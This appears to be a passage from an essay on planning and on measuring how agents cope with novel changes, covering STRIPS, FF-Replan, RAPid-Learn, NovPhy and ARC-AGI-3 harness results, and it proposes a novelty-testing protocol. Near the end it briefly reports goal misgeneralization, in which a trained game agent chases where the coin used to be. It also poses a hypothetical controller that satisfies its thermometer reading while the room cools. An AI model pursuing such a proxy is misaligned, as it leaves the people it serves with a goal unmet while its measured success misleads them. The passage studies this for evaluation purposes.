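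Fikes describes a run he expected from the robot. The task is to push three boxes together, but the robot's model puts the first box in the wrong place, omits another box that is in the way, and shows a closed door as open. The robot bumps into the missing box, backs off, photographs it and adds it to the model. It then finds nothing where the first box should be, takes another picture, and discovers that the first two boxes are already touching, so it skips pushing them together. When it finds the door closed, none of the sets is true. STRIPS plans a detour through a third room to fetch the last box, and the robot returns to the old plan for the final push.

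Nobody had stored this detour, and the same programs could recover from many other arrangements of boxes and doors. But the model already had statements for where boxes are and whether doors are open. The monitor corrects those statements but not the descriptions of actions. Fikes's guarantee that the remaining steps will work holds only if each action has its listed effects. Suppose someone crosses the wires to the robot's wheels, so that every attempt to approach a box takes it further away. As long as the robot is in the same room as the box, the conditions for approaching it are still true, so the monitor selects the same action again. Its algorithm does not count the attempts.

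In *Learning and Executing Generalized Robot Plans*, Fikes, Hart and Nilsson (1972) made stored plans more flexible by replacing particular objects with variables. In a hypothetical example, a robot plans to push a box to a window and climb on it, but finds another box already there. The program monitoring the plan lets the robot use that box, because the plan only requires some box under the window.

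Someone or something still has to turn events into statements a planner can use. SIPE, a later planning system that Wilkins (1984) describes in *Monitoring the Execution of Plans in SIPE*, is designed to receive new information in this form, so it doesn't do the difficult job of turning sensor readings into statements.

### Winning a contest by ignoring chance

FF-Replan won the first international contest for planning under uncertainty, in 2004. The organizers gave each entrant a list of actions with their possible outcomes and allowed thirty attempts at each problem. Yoon, Fern and Givan report in *FF-Replan* (2007) that most entrants weighed outcomes by their probability. FF-Replan instead kept only the most likely outcome of each action, planned as if that outcome were certain, and planned again whenever something else happened. A later version turned every possible outcome into a separate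 action, so it planned as if it could choose which outcome occurred.

The later version of FF-Replan succeeded in all thirty attempts at each of the contest's fourteen problems about stacking blocks and delivering boxes. In these problems, a planner can recover from mishaps, for example by picking up a dropped block. Two driving problems show how much being able to recover matters. In both, tyres sometimes go flat and only one of two routes has spares. In one problem, the driver can call for a spare, and both versions of FF-Replan arrived in all thirty attempts. In the other, a flat tyre with no spare ends the journey, and both versions arrived in only seven attempts, while another entrant arrived in all thirty.

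Little and Thiebaux (2007), in *Probabilistic planning vs replanning*, identified the kinds of problems on which this approach fails. *Probabilistically interesting planning problems* (2018) summarizes their conditions. There must be more than one path to the goal, and the planner's choice must affect which path it takes. There must also be a dead end that one action makes more likely than another, though either action could still lead to the goal.

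One example is a person stuck on a roof after the ladder has fallen. If he calls out, someone will certainly put it back. If he climbs down without it, he has a 40 per cent chance of falling and breaking his neck. A planner that considers only the most likely outcome of each action treats the climb as safe, and chooses it because it takes fewer steps than getting help. If he then falls, the planner can't recover by making a new plan.

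One repair treats each outcome as a separate action whose cost is the negative logarithm of its probability. The climb then has a cost of 0.51 and calling for help has a cost of 0, so the planner chooses to call for help. But suppose nobody is within earshot, and the person can instead slide onto a balcony on the left or the right, each with a probability of one half, and walk down safely from either. The planner still chooses the climb, even though sliding always works, because it treats reaching each balcony as a separate action with a cost of 0.69.

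None of these outcomes is a novel perturbation, because the contest organizers listed them all in advance. FF-Replan, much like the homeostat, succeeds because its surroundings usually allow another try, so its success partly reflects how forgiving those surroundings are. In tests on the 2006 problems, FF-Replan had a higher success rate than the official winner in eight of nine groups of problems. Yoon and colleagues similarly took this as a sign that most of the problems were too easy, and they suggested using a re-planner to help design harder ones.

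### New combinations and new elements

A planner can handle a new combination of known elements by searching. STRIPS had no stored route through the third room, but its model contained the rooms, the doors and an action for going through a door. Searching longer does not help with a new element, because the model cannot express it.

*RAPid-Learn* (Goel, Shukla and colleagues, 2022) combined a planner with a learning program to deal with new elements. The test world is a grid based on the video game Minecraft, where the agent has to make a pogo stick. It breaks trees to get logs, turns the logs into planks and sticks, taps a tree for rubber, and combines the parts at a crafting table. The planner works out these steps from operators, which are STRIPS-like descriptions of actions.

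The experimenters then change the world. In one case, rubber comes only from a new kind of tree, and the agent has to stand one block away and place the tap beside it. The planner still produces a plan, but the step that extracts rubber fails. Its model has no statement for standing one block away from a tree, so the planner cannot represent the solution.

The learning program then takes over. It tries small actions, such as turning or stepping forward, and gets 1,000 points for reaching a state from which the planner can complete the task. It loses 350 points if it gets past the failed step but has used up materials that the rest of the plan needs, and one point for each step that leads to neither outcome. It favours the new actions and the one that failed, and the planner sometimes takes it to the new object first. Once the learner has a reliable method, the system stores it as a way to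 carry out the failed operator and returns to the plan.

The table shows average results for a version of RAPid-Learn that gives extra weight to promising actions it has tried least. It also shows results for the faster of two ordinary learning programs, which had already trained in the unchanged world.

| Change | RAPid-Learn: steps to adapt | RAPid-Learn: success rate | Ordinary learner: steps to adapt | Ordinary learner: success rate |
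|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rubber only from a new tree | 28,500 | 95% | Did not adapt | – |
| Axe needed for trees, and crafting table on fire (easy versions) | 4,020 | 97% | 176,000 | 93% |
| Axe needed, and the agent must fetch it | 2,350 | 95% | 98,000 | 90% |
| Crafting table on fire, and the agent must fetch water | 8,610 | 98% | 167,000 | 90% |
| Trees give planks but no logs | 6,820 | 86% | 68,600 | 93% |

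Where the ordinary learner adapted at all, it needed 10 to 44 times as many steps, although it ended with a higher success rate in the world without logs. Goel and colleagues did not test a planner on its own. It would presumably have failed every time, because they chose changes that break the original plan and cannot be solved using only the planner's existing statements.

The learner also had a lot of help. The environment supplied the new actions, such as placing the tap, and the agent's sensors could already distinguish the new objects. The agent could restart the task many times, so wasting wood only lost it points. The planner supplied the target states, but the learner found the solution by trial and error. If planning is the mark of agency, this recovery from a new element is poor evidence of agency.

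### Changes that reveal the method

Experimenters can choose a change that different methods respond to differently. Tolman and Honzik did this in 1930 with rats in a maze that had a short, a medium and a long path to food. The short and medium paths shared a final stretch. Once the rats preferred the shorter paths, the experimenters blocked the shared stretch. A rat that had only learned to rank the paths would turn back and try the medium path. Most of the rats took the long path, as a planner would after deleting the shared stretch from its map.

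In a better-known experiment from 1946, Tolman, Ritchie and Kalish blocked a path that rats had learned and offered eighteen new ones that fanned out. As the radio station WVAS (2013) explains, rats that had only learned which movements brought food should choose a path close to the old one, while rats with a mental map should choose a path like number 6, which pointed towards the food. WVAS reports that the rats did "exactly that", but only about a third of them chose path 6, which is still far more than one in eighteen. But a lamp near the food could have guided them without a map. Later experiments with this kind of maze gave mixed results, and Kim (2022), in *A historical examination of the evidence for cognitive maps*, remarks that psychology textbooks never seem to mention them.

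More recent experiments separate changes in reward from changes in transitions (which state follows which). *Toward the Emergence of Intelligent Control* describes a version for people. Participants first see two sequences of three pictures. For example, A leads to B, then C and 10 points, while X leads to Y, then Z and 1 point. They then see the sequences again from the middle picture onwards, with one change. Either the rewards swap, so that C is worth 1 point and Z is worth 10, or the transitions swap, so that B leads to Z and Y leads to C. Finally, they choose between A and X, which they have not seen since the change. X is the better choice in both cases.

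A system that stores only a value for each starting picture chooses A in both cases. A planner that has learned the change follows each sequence to its end and chooses X in both. Another method, the successor representation, gets only one of them right. It stores a table M of how often each state is likely to follow from each other state, and calculates the value of a state x as

V(x) = Σ M(x, y) · r(y)

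where r(y) is the reward in state y and the sum runs over all states. M gives less weight to later visits, but the example works without this. At first, M(A, C) is 1 and M(A, Z) is 0. If the rewards swap, the formula immediately gives 1 for A and 10 for X. If the transitions swap, the participant updates the table's entries for B and Y but not those for A and X, so the formula still gives 10 for A.

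*Reward Bases* makes the same point about changed rewards, which are trivial to handle once the table M is in memory. *Predictive representations can link model-based reinforcement learning to model-free mechanisms* adds that a system can learn such a table with the same kind of simple updating that builds habits. The system can therefore respond at once to a changed goal without searching through possible actions.

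In *The successor representation in human reinforcement learning* (Momennejad, Russek and colleagues, 2017), people adjusted their choices better after rewards changed than after transitions changed. A planner with an accurate, up-to-date model would do equally well after both, so the result suggests that people rely partly on stored predictions. It could also mean that people plan but are slow to learn new transitions. *The successor representation in high-risk drinking and alcohol-related contexts* includes simulations of such a planner, with a learning rate of 0.9 for rewards and 0.3 for transitions. Either way, people can plan but may still miss a change that a complete search of an accurate model would account for.

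### Taxi routes and hidden plans

Trained neural networks can fail after a much smaller change. In *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024) trained networks on turn-by-turn directions from New York taxi journeys. Undisturbed, the networks almost always produced valid routes. But when the researchers replaced about one turn in a hundred with another legal one, a network trained on shortest routes completed only about two-thirds of its journeys. A map reconstructed from that network's directions contained streets that do not exist.

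The detours moved the car to a different junction but left the city unchanged. This is a displaced state, the kind of perturbation a thermostat corrects. A network trained on random walks through the streets coped much better, presumably because its training included far more of the positions a detour can lead to. *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (Vafa, Chang and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar gap. A network trained on planetary orbits predicted them well, but when the researchers adapted it to predict the forces on the planets, its answers did not follow Newton's law of gravity.

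Other networks do seem to plan. *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Bush, Chung and colleagues, 2025) studies a network that learned to play Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes onto targets, without being given a model of the game or a search procedure. The researchers could read from its internal activity where it would move and which way it would push each box. When they altered that activity, the network often followed the altered plan. This is much stronger evidence of planning than good play alone. But new Sokoban levels only rearrange the same walls, boxes and targets, so the experiment doesn't test whether the network can plan around elements it has never seen.

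*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) reports that before Claude 3.5 Haiku, a language model made by Anthropic, began the second line of a rhyming couplet, its internal activity represented possible words for the end of that line. When the researchers suppressed one of these words, the model wrote a line that led naturally to a different rhyme.

Evidence that a network has an internal model does not establish how it will respond when the world changes. *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (Zhu, 2026) assumes that the rules of an environment stay the same within an episode, although they can differ between episodes. Crossing the wires of a heat pump halfway through an episode breaks this assumption, unless the model treats the wiring as part of the changing state.

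We have less direct evidence about how language-model agents, which act through software tools, re-plan. *ARE* (Meta, 2025) introduced Gaia2, a set of tasks in a simulated phone environment that can change while the agent is working. OpenAI's GPT-5 had the best overall score, at 42 per cent, but much stronger models have appeared since. The design of the tasks is more informative than the score. In one example, the user asks the agent to arrange a property viewing with a friend and says what to do if she suggests another property or time. The agent has to notice her reply and change its plan, but the user has already anticipated this kind of change.

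### Whether a planner is a larger thermostat

These limits support an objection to treating planners as a separate kind of system. A planner, like a thermostat, follows a fixed program, and its model allows only certain hypotheses about the world. On this argument, planning is fixed compensation for every change the model can express, and a planner that allows for a negative g would differ from the patched thermostat only in covering more cases.

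The usual reply is that search covers far more cases than anyone could prepare for. A robot in a building with 20 doors, each open or closed, could face more than a million patterns, as many as there were entries in Ginsberg's table for 20 features. A planner can find a route in every pattern that has one, using a map, 20 statements about the doors and one description of going through a door, without anyone having to consider the patterns one at a time.

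Handling many cases does not by itself answer the objection, because a thermostat's single rule also covers every temperature on the scale. But all those temperatures call for the same calculation, which the engineer worked out in advance. For the robot, closing a single door can require a completely different route. Its builders foresaw that it would have to find routes through open doors but did not work out the routes, whereas the installer who patched the thermostat foresaw both faults and worked out the answer to each.

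The objection works better against the idea that a planner can cope with anything new. It also shows that whether something counts as a new combination or a new element depends on the system's vocabulary. In RAPid-Learn, the planner could not represent how to get rubber from the new tree. The learner could get it through a new sequence of actions already on its list: walking to the right place, placing the tap and extracting the rubber. That list was also fixed, and the learner would have failed too if the experimenters had not added the action of placing the tap.

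## How survival of novelty could be measured

The step counts for RAPid-Learn come from a kind of experiment that several groups have tried to standardize. Experimenters let a system master a simulated world, change something in it, and record how far performance falls and how much it recovers. The groups differ on which changes to include, how many attempts to allow, and what to compare the result with. Each of these choices affects whether a high score is evidence of agency.

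### Swapped keys and a free chest

*NovGrid* (Balloch, Lin and colleagues, 2022) describes a tool that changes small grid worlds while a learning program trains in them. In one world, the program has to fetch a key, open a door and reach a goal. After 500,000 training steps, the key stops working and a second key opens the door instead. The best route is as long as before, so Balloch and colleagues call the swap a delta novelty. A barrier novelty lengthens the best route, such as a door that now needs two keys, and a shortcut novelty shortens it, such as a door that no longer locks.

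Their measure of the immediate damage is called resilience. Let R_old be the reward that the program earns in the changed world before it learns anything new, and R_random the reward of a program that acts at random there. Then

resilience = R_old − R_random

They also measure the reward after one full attempt in the changed world, the reward once learning has settled, and the number of steps it takes to settle. After the key swap, a standard learning program had a resilience of 0.05 and earned 0.22 after one attempt. Its reward settled at about 0.8 after roughly 300,000 more steps. Whether the program counts as surviving the key swap could therefore depend on whether a report gives only its resilience or only its settled reward.

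A comparison with random behaviour shows how much of the old skill still works, but not whether the change did any harm. For example, a program that ignores wall colour keeps its full reward when the walls are repainted, while a random program still earns nothing. The program that ignores colour then gets the highest possible resilience score for a change that didn't affect it.

Goel, Wei and colleagues (2024), in *NovelGym*, used a measure that exposes harmless changes. Let S_before be the success rate before the change and S_after the success rate just after it, before the system has adapted. Then

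impact = S_before − S_after

If a novelty has zero impact, the agent had nothing to survive. RAPid-Learn was tested again in the pogo-stick world, alongside an ordinary learning program that had trained there for four million steps.

| Change | RAPid-Learn: impact | RAPid-Learn: steps to adapt | Ordinary learner: impact | Ordinary learner: steps to adapt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trees need an axe | 0.69 | 68,160 | 1.00 | 114,240 |
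| Trading works only from one square away | 0.50 | 96,480 | 0.94 | 350,880 |
| Fences surround the logs | 0.41 | 66,400 | 1.00 | 701,760 |
| The crafting table is on fire | 1.00 | 252,000 | 1.00 | 127,200 |
| A chest holds every ingredient | None | – | 0.01 | – |

Goel and colleagues write that the hybrid programs adapted faster to every change, but in their own results the ordinary learner dealt with the fire in about half the steps. Relative to the time each took before the change, RAPid-Learn's final solutions were also slower than the ordinary learner's.

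A program that collects from the chest gets everything it needs for the pogo stick. The ordinary learner hardly used the chest, and RAPid-Learn never responded to it, because it adapts only when an action fails. By success rate alone, both programs survived an unfamiliar change perfectly, although neither had to respond to it.

### Moving the slingshot

DARPA's SAIL-ON programme treats a situation as novel if it violates a stated or unstated assumption in an agent's model of the outside world. A working group in the programme sorted such situations into eight levels. *NovPhy* (Gamage, Pinto and colleagues, 2023) adds one change for each of these levels to a version of Angry Birds, a game in which the player destroys pigs by shooting birds from a slingshot.

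They scored systems on a run of n changed tasks. Let p_i be the proportion of runs in which a system passes the i-th of these tasks. Two averages summarize the results:

overall success = (p_1 + … + p_n) / n

late success = the same average over the last m tasks only

A system that fails the first 20 of 40 changed tasks and passes the last 20 has a late success of 1 and an overall success of 0.5. The table gives late success for 47 people and for two versions of one learned policy, one frozen and one with an added component that learns new responses. The last column is the difference between the two versions.

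| Level | Change | People | Frozen policy | Adapting policy | Gain from adapting |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Objects | Pigs or blocks in a new colour | 0.95 | 0.65 | 0.79 | 0.14 |
| Agents | A fan blows objects sideways | 0.85 | 0.06 | 0.73 | 0.67 |
| Actions | An updraught gets stronger | 0.78 | 0.07 | 0.56 | 0.49 |
| Interactions | Round wooden blocks become magnetic | 0.69 | 0.10 | 0.75 | 0.65 |
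| Relations | The slingshot moves to the other side | 0.97 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Environments | Gravity points upwards | 0.92 | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| Goals | The updraught becomes a downdraught | 0.78 | 0.07 | 0.45 | 0.38 |
| Events | A storm starts after the first bird | 0.76 | 0.27 | 0.21 | −0.06 |

The adapting policy has its highest score on the new colours, but the frozen policy does nearly as well there, so little of that score comes from adapting. With the fan, the adapting policy scores slightly lower but beats the frozen policy by much more. In the storm, it scores slightly below the frozen policy, but the difference is well within the spread of the results.

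On the magnetic blocks, people had only four changed tasks and the policy had forty. The policy appears to do better, but Gamage and colleagues found that it had not matched people by its fourth changed task.

None of the eleven programs tested passed a task with the slingshot on the other side, the change that people found easiest. The learned policies aimed with a trajectory calculator that the experimenters had supplied for the normal game, and the policies could not adjust it. Under inverted gravity, the best program fired at random and had a success rate of 3 per cent.

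The levels are therefore kinds of change, not steps on a scale. Molineaux and colleagues list relations and interactions in the opposite order. Their definition of the "actions" level covers only other agents' behaviour, so it excludes crossed wires, which change the effect of the system's own actions.

Gamage and colleagues also measured whether players noticed a change. Players correctly reported 96 per cent of the changes, usually on the first changed task. But when the updraught got stronger in the simplest type of task, those who noticed did no better than those who missed it, so detecting a change and surviving it need separate scores.

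### Distance from the old solution

None of these measures captures how far a new task lies from the old one. François Chollet, who created the ARC tests of reasoning, proposed a measure of that distance in *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019). It uses H(x), the length of the shortest program that produces x, and H(x | y), the length of the shortest program that produces x when y is already available. Let Train be the shortest program that does best on the training tasks, and Sol the shortest one that reaches the required skill on the test. Then

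generalization difficulty = H(Sol | Train) / H(Sol)

The result is close to 0 if the training solution already contains the test solution, and close to 1 if it is no help.

Suppose the shortest programs for a working heat pump and a reversed one each take 200 bits. Given the first program, the second needs only an instruction to change a sign. If that instruction takes 10 bits, the generalization difficulty is 0.05. For a dead pump, a program that opens the door to the warm room might take 240 bits, of which 120 are new, for a difficulty of 0.5. By this measure, a reversed pump is much closer to the familiar case than a dead one is. No algorithm can calculate H in general, so an experimenter has to use estimates like these.

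Chollet also distinguished situations that are new only to a system from those that are new to its developers too. The first time the patched thermostat's wires are crossed, the situation is new to the thermostat but not to its installer.

### ARC-AGI-3 and the two harnesses

The closest thing to a large test of this kind is ARC-AGI-3, a set of 135 small games that ARC Prize, Chollet's foundation, released in March 2026. The player sees a coloured grid of 64 by 64 squares and has to find out, without instructions, what each action does and what counts as winning. According to *Schema* (2026), later levels combine the mechanics of earlier ones into harder puzzles, and 110 of the games are unpublished.

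If a person needs h actions to finish a level and the system needs a, the system's score for that level is

(h / a)²

up to a maximum. Exploratory actions count as much as any others, so a system that needs twice as many actions as a person gets 25 per cent, and one that needs ten times as many gets 1 per cent. This makes trial and error expensive. In a preview in 2025, the winning entry searched by brute force for actions that changed the picture, and it did far worse once the scoring took efficiency into account.

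The standard for a human-level score has also changed. The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans* reports that, at launch, h came from the second-best of ten first-time players and the maximum was 100 per cent. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) instead takes h from an upper-median player and allows up to 115 per cent.

People could solve every game, while the best AI model scored 0.37 per cent at launch. By late July, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 had reached 30.2 per cent. In September, ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reported two scores for the new model on the same unpublished games, 62.7 per cent and 99.9 per cent.

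The two results came from different harnesses, which are the programs that connect a model to a game. The Standard harness is the same for every company's models and carries forward only the notes the model chooses to write down. The Provider Adapter also preserves the model's hidden reasoning from one action to the next and condenses long histories. The two headline figures also come from different reasoning settings. At the highest setting, the model scored 62.7 per cent in the Standard harness and 98.6 per cent in the adapter. Two settings lower, it scored 54.8 and 99.9 per cent. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that with the reasoning setting turned off, Astra still scored 96.7 per cent in the adapter, 34 points above its best result in the Standard harness.

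In July, OpenAI complained in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) that the Standard harness threw away the reasoning of its earlier model GPT-5.6 Sol, and eventually its oldest moves too, so the model had to work out each game afresh after every action. Keeping the reasoning and condensing the history raised the model's score on the published games from 13.3 to 38.3 per cent.

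Astra's two results came from the same model in different systems, so neither measures the model alone. The first system gave the model a notebook, and the second added a working memory. The second result is more relevant to how Astra copes with unfamiliar games in ordinary use, since OpenAI's products keep the reasoning. There is a reason to prefer the first when comparing models from different companies under identical conditions.

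A harness can also contain the answers. Using a harness that people had built by hand for one game, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 97.1 per cent on that game and 0 on an unfamiliar one. Much of the credit for the first score belongs to the people who built the harness, as it does with the patched thermostat. Chollet makes a similar distinction in The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, where he accepts general settings that are available to every customer but rejects software that contains knowledge of the test. By that standard, the adapter gave Astra a memory but did not supply the solution.

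ARC Prize also looked at how Astra played. In the adapter, at the highest setting, it used fewer actions than the median person on 96 per cent of levels. In a third harness, which let it run its own code, it wrote a separate set of tools for each game. For a maze with guards, these included a route finder, a model of the patrols and a program that compared its predictions with what happened. Such tools are much better evidence of planning than a success rate, because researchers can inspect the predictions and the search directly.

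It is less clear why some systems score badly. *Transforming Integer Grids to Spatial Intuition*, a November 2026 paper, argues that perception matters more than planning. The Decoder concluded from the hand-built harness that perception was not the obstacle, but the harness could have handled perception in the one game it was built for.

ARC-AGI-3 also lacks the earlier performance that a perturbation test needs for comparison, because it puts a system into an unfamiliar world instead of changing one that the system has mastered. ARC Prize says that the games are deterministic and closed-ended, unlike the real world, and does not claim that Astra has general intelligence.

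### A protocol assembled from these parts

The following protocol draws on the measures above but is not an established test. The experimenter first sets the target, the time limit and the boundary of the system. In the heated room, the target might be a temperature between 19 and 21 degrees within twelve hours, and the system might include the controller, its memory and its thermometer but not the pump. Astra's two scores show why the description of the system should mention the memory.

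Next, the experimenter states which history a change will be compared with to decide whether it is new. To find out whether a system worked out its own response, the experimenter needs the system's specification and training record.

The experimenter can then grade each change c by its improbability:

novelty of c = −log₂ P(c | history)

If half of all recorded disturbances are cold nights, another cold night has a novelty of 1 bit. A change that has never occurred has no frequency, so its probability must come from a rule. Laplace's rule adds one imaginary case of the event and one of its absence. If a log lists 998 faults and none is a reversed pump, the rule gives a reversed pump a 1 in 1,000 chance of being the next fault, or about 10 bits of novelty. But it gives the same figure to every other fault missing from the log, so deciding which of them are more novel requires judging how closely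 each resembles past cases. The problem is worse for a language model, because its training record is enormous and outsiders can seldom search it.

Improbability alone would reward a thermostat for surviving curtains in a shade that nobody has recorded before. The experimenter therefore subtracts the score B of a baseline that cannot adapt from the system's own score S:

credit for c = S(c) − B(c)

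Both scores are 1 for the curtains, so the credit is zero. In *NovPhy*, the frozen policy is the baseline. For a network that adapts through its memory, the experimenter has to erase the memory as well as freeze the parameters.

A system may also fail an unfamiliar task because the task is hard rather than new, so the two versions should be about equally difficult for a system that knows both well. Crossed wires and a sudden frost of 10 degrees below zero are a suitable pair for the heated room because both initially cool it at the same rate. If the pump is strong enough to correct both, the speed of cooling cannot explain why a controller survives the frost but fails with crossed wires. The swapped keys in *NovGrid* are matched similarly, since the best route stays the same length.

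First attempts need a separate score from later ones. A system that finds the right response by luck 2 per cent of the time will find it at least once in 100 attempts with probability

1 − 0.98¹⁰⁰ = 0.87

A homeostat could do very well on such a test, but its score for first attempts would be 0.02. The difference would show up after a change in which the first mistake is penalized.

The last check is whether the system still pursues the same target. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2022), Langosco, Koch and colleagues trained a program on a video game in which a coin always lay at the far end of the level. When they put the coin somewhere else, the program still jumped over obstacles skilfully, but it often ran past the coin to the end of the level, where the coin had been during training.

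The same thing could happen in the heated room. Suppose a learned controller has trained only in rooms where the thermometer hung away from any source of heat, and someone then moves the thermometer next to a lamp. The controller holds the reading at 20 degrees while the room sinks to 15, and a tester who records only the reading counts this as a complete success. To catch this, the tester has to separate the reading from the room's temperature, which always went together in training, and measure both. Kenton and colleagues' method of cutting an action off from one of its effects can help show which of the two the system is pursuing.

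### Four grades and three rankings

Suppose that the protocol produces four grades of novelty, from routine changes in grade 1 to changes without any precedent in grade 4. These success rates are invented:

| | Grade 1 | Grade 2 | Grade 3 | Grade 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thermostat | 1 | 0.2 | 0 | 0 |
| Adaptive controller | 1 | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0 |
| Planner | 0.95 | 0.9 | 0.7 | 0.3 |

A single score requires a weight for each of the four grades. The weights could be how often each grade occurs in everyday use, for example 0.9, 0.08, 0.015 and 0.005. They could also be equal, or they could be each grade's improbability, calculated from those everyday frequencies with the formula above and scaled to add up to 1.

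| Weights | Thermostat | Adaptive controller | Planner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyday frequency | 0.916 | 0.974 | 0.939 |
| Equal | 0.30 | 0.50 | 0.71 |
| Improbability | 0.05 | 0.23 | 0.57 |

The adaptive controller ranks first with everyday weights, and the planner ranks first with the other two sets of weights. Subtracting the thermostat's score from each system's score would not change these rankings, because every system in a row would lose the same amount. In the first row, the adaptive controller would then score 0.058 and the planner 0.023.

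The two leaders are equally good at grade 2, so its weight does not affect which of them wins. With weights w₁, w₃ and w₄ for the other grades, the planner comes out ahead when

0.6w₃ + 0.3w₄ > 0.05w₁

The planner fails one routine change in twenty and the adaptive controller fails none, but the planner survives many more of the unusual changes. If grades 3 and 4 have the same weight, the planner scores higher overall when that weight is more than an eighteenth of the weight for routine changes.

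A landlord choosing a heating system should use the everyday weights, because they give the proportion of disturbances after which the room will be warm. Someone investigating agency has a reason to give the rare grades more weight. All three systems handle routine changes almost perfectly, so those changes hardly help to distinguish a fixed rule from a worked-out response. But this argument doesn't determine the exact weights, and it holds only if the worked-out response is what matters. Those who equate agency with robustness could reasonably keep the everyday weights and rank the adaptive controller first.

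It is safer to publish the four success rates and let readers apply their own weights. The rates for rare grades also need error bars. If the planner's 0.3 at grade 4 comes from ten trials, the standard error is about 0.14, and weighting by improbability gives this imprecise figure the most influence.

### A test that wears out

Once a change is published, it soon stops being new to some systems. ARC Prize keeps most of its games hidden to prevent memorization, but developers can still train a model on similar ones. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* notes that Anthropic developed Opus 5 after the format of ARC-AGI-3 became public. On Witness, a private set of puzzle games by Guanghan Ning, Opus 5 improved on its predecessor, Opus 4.8, by much less than it had on ARC-AGI-3. It stated the hidden rules of one conventional puzzle before its first move, but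 scored below Opus 4.8 on a game that combined rules in a less familiar way. Ning considers this consistent with training on similar games, though his test cannot show what Anthropic trained the model on.

By December, *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reported scores of 100 per cent for GPT-6.2 Astra with a provider adapter and 72.56 per cent for the winner of the open competition. Whether scores this high come from better reasoning or from familiarity, they make the test less useful for comparing the strongest systems. An experimenter can keep some changes secret and use each only once per system. Nobody else can then check the test beforehand, so the experimenter should publish the changes afterwards and retire them.

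Even a secret set of changes is only a sample of the possible changes. People, for example, would score zero on a change that removed the air from the room. A score therefore depends on which changes the experimenter chose, and a zero in the highest grade does not show that a system lacks agency.

A high score doesn't show that a system has agency. Astra's results show that it can learn the rules of unfamiliar games very quickly and use them to win. But in every game, the designers had decided what counted as winning and the testers had set the model to play, so the scores can't be used to tell whether Astra would pursue a goal that nobody had given it.
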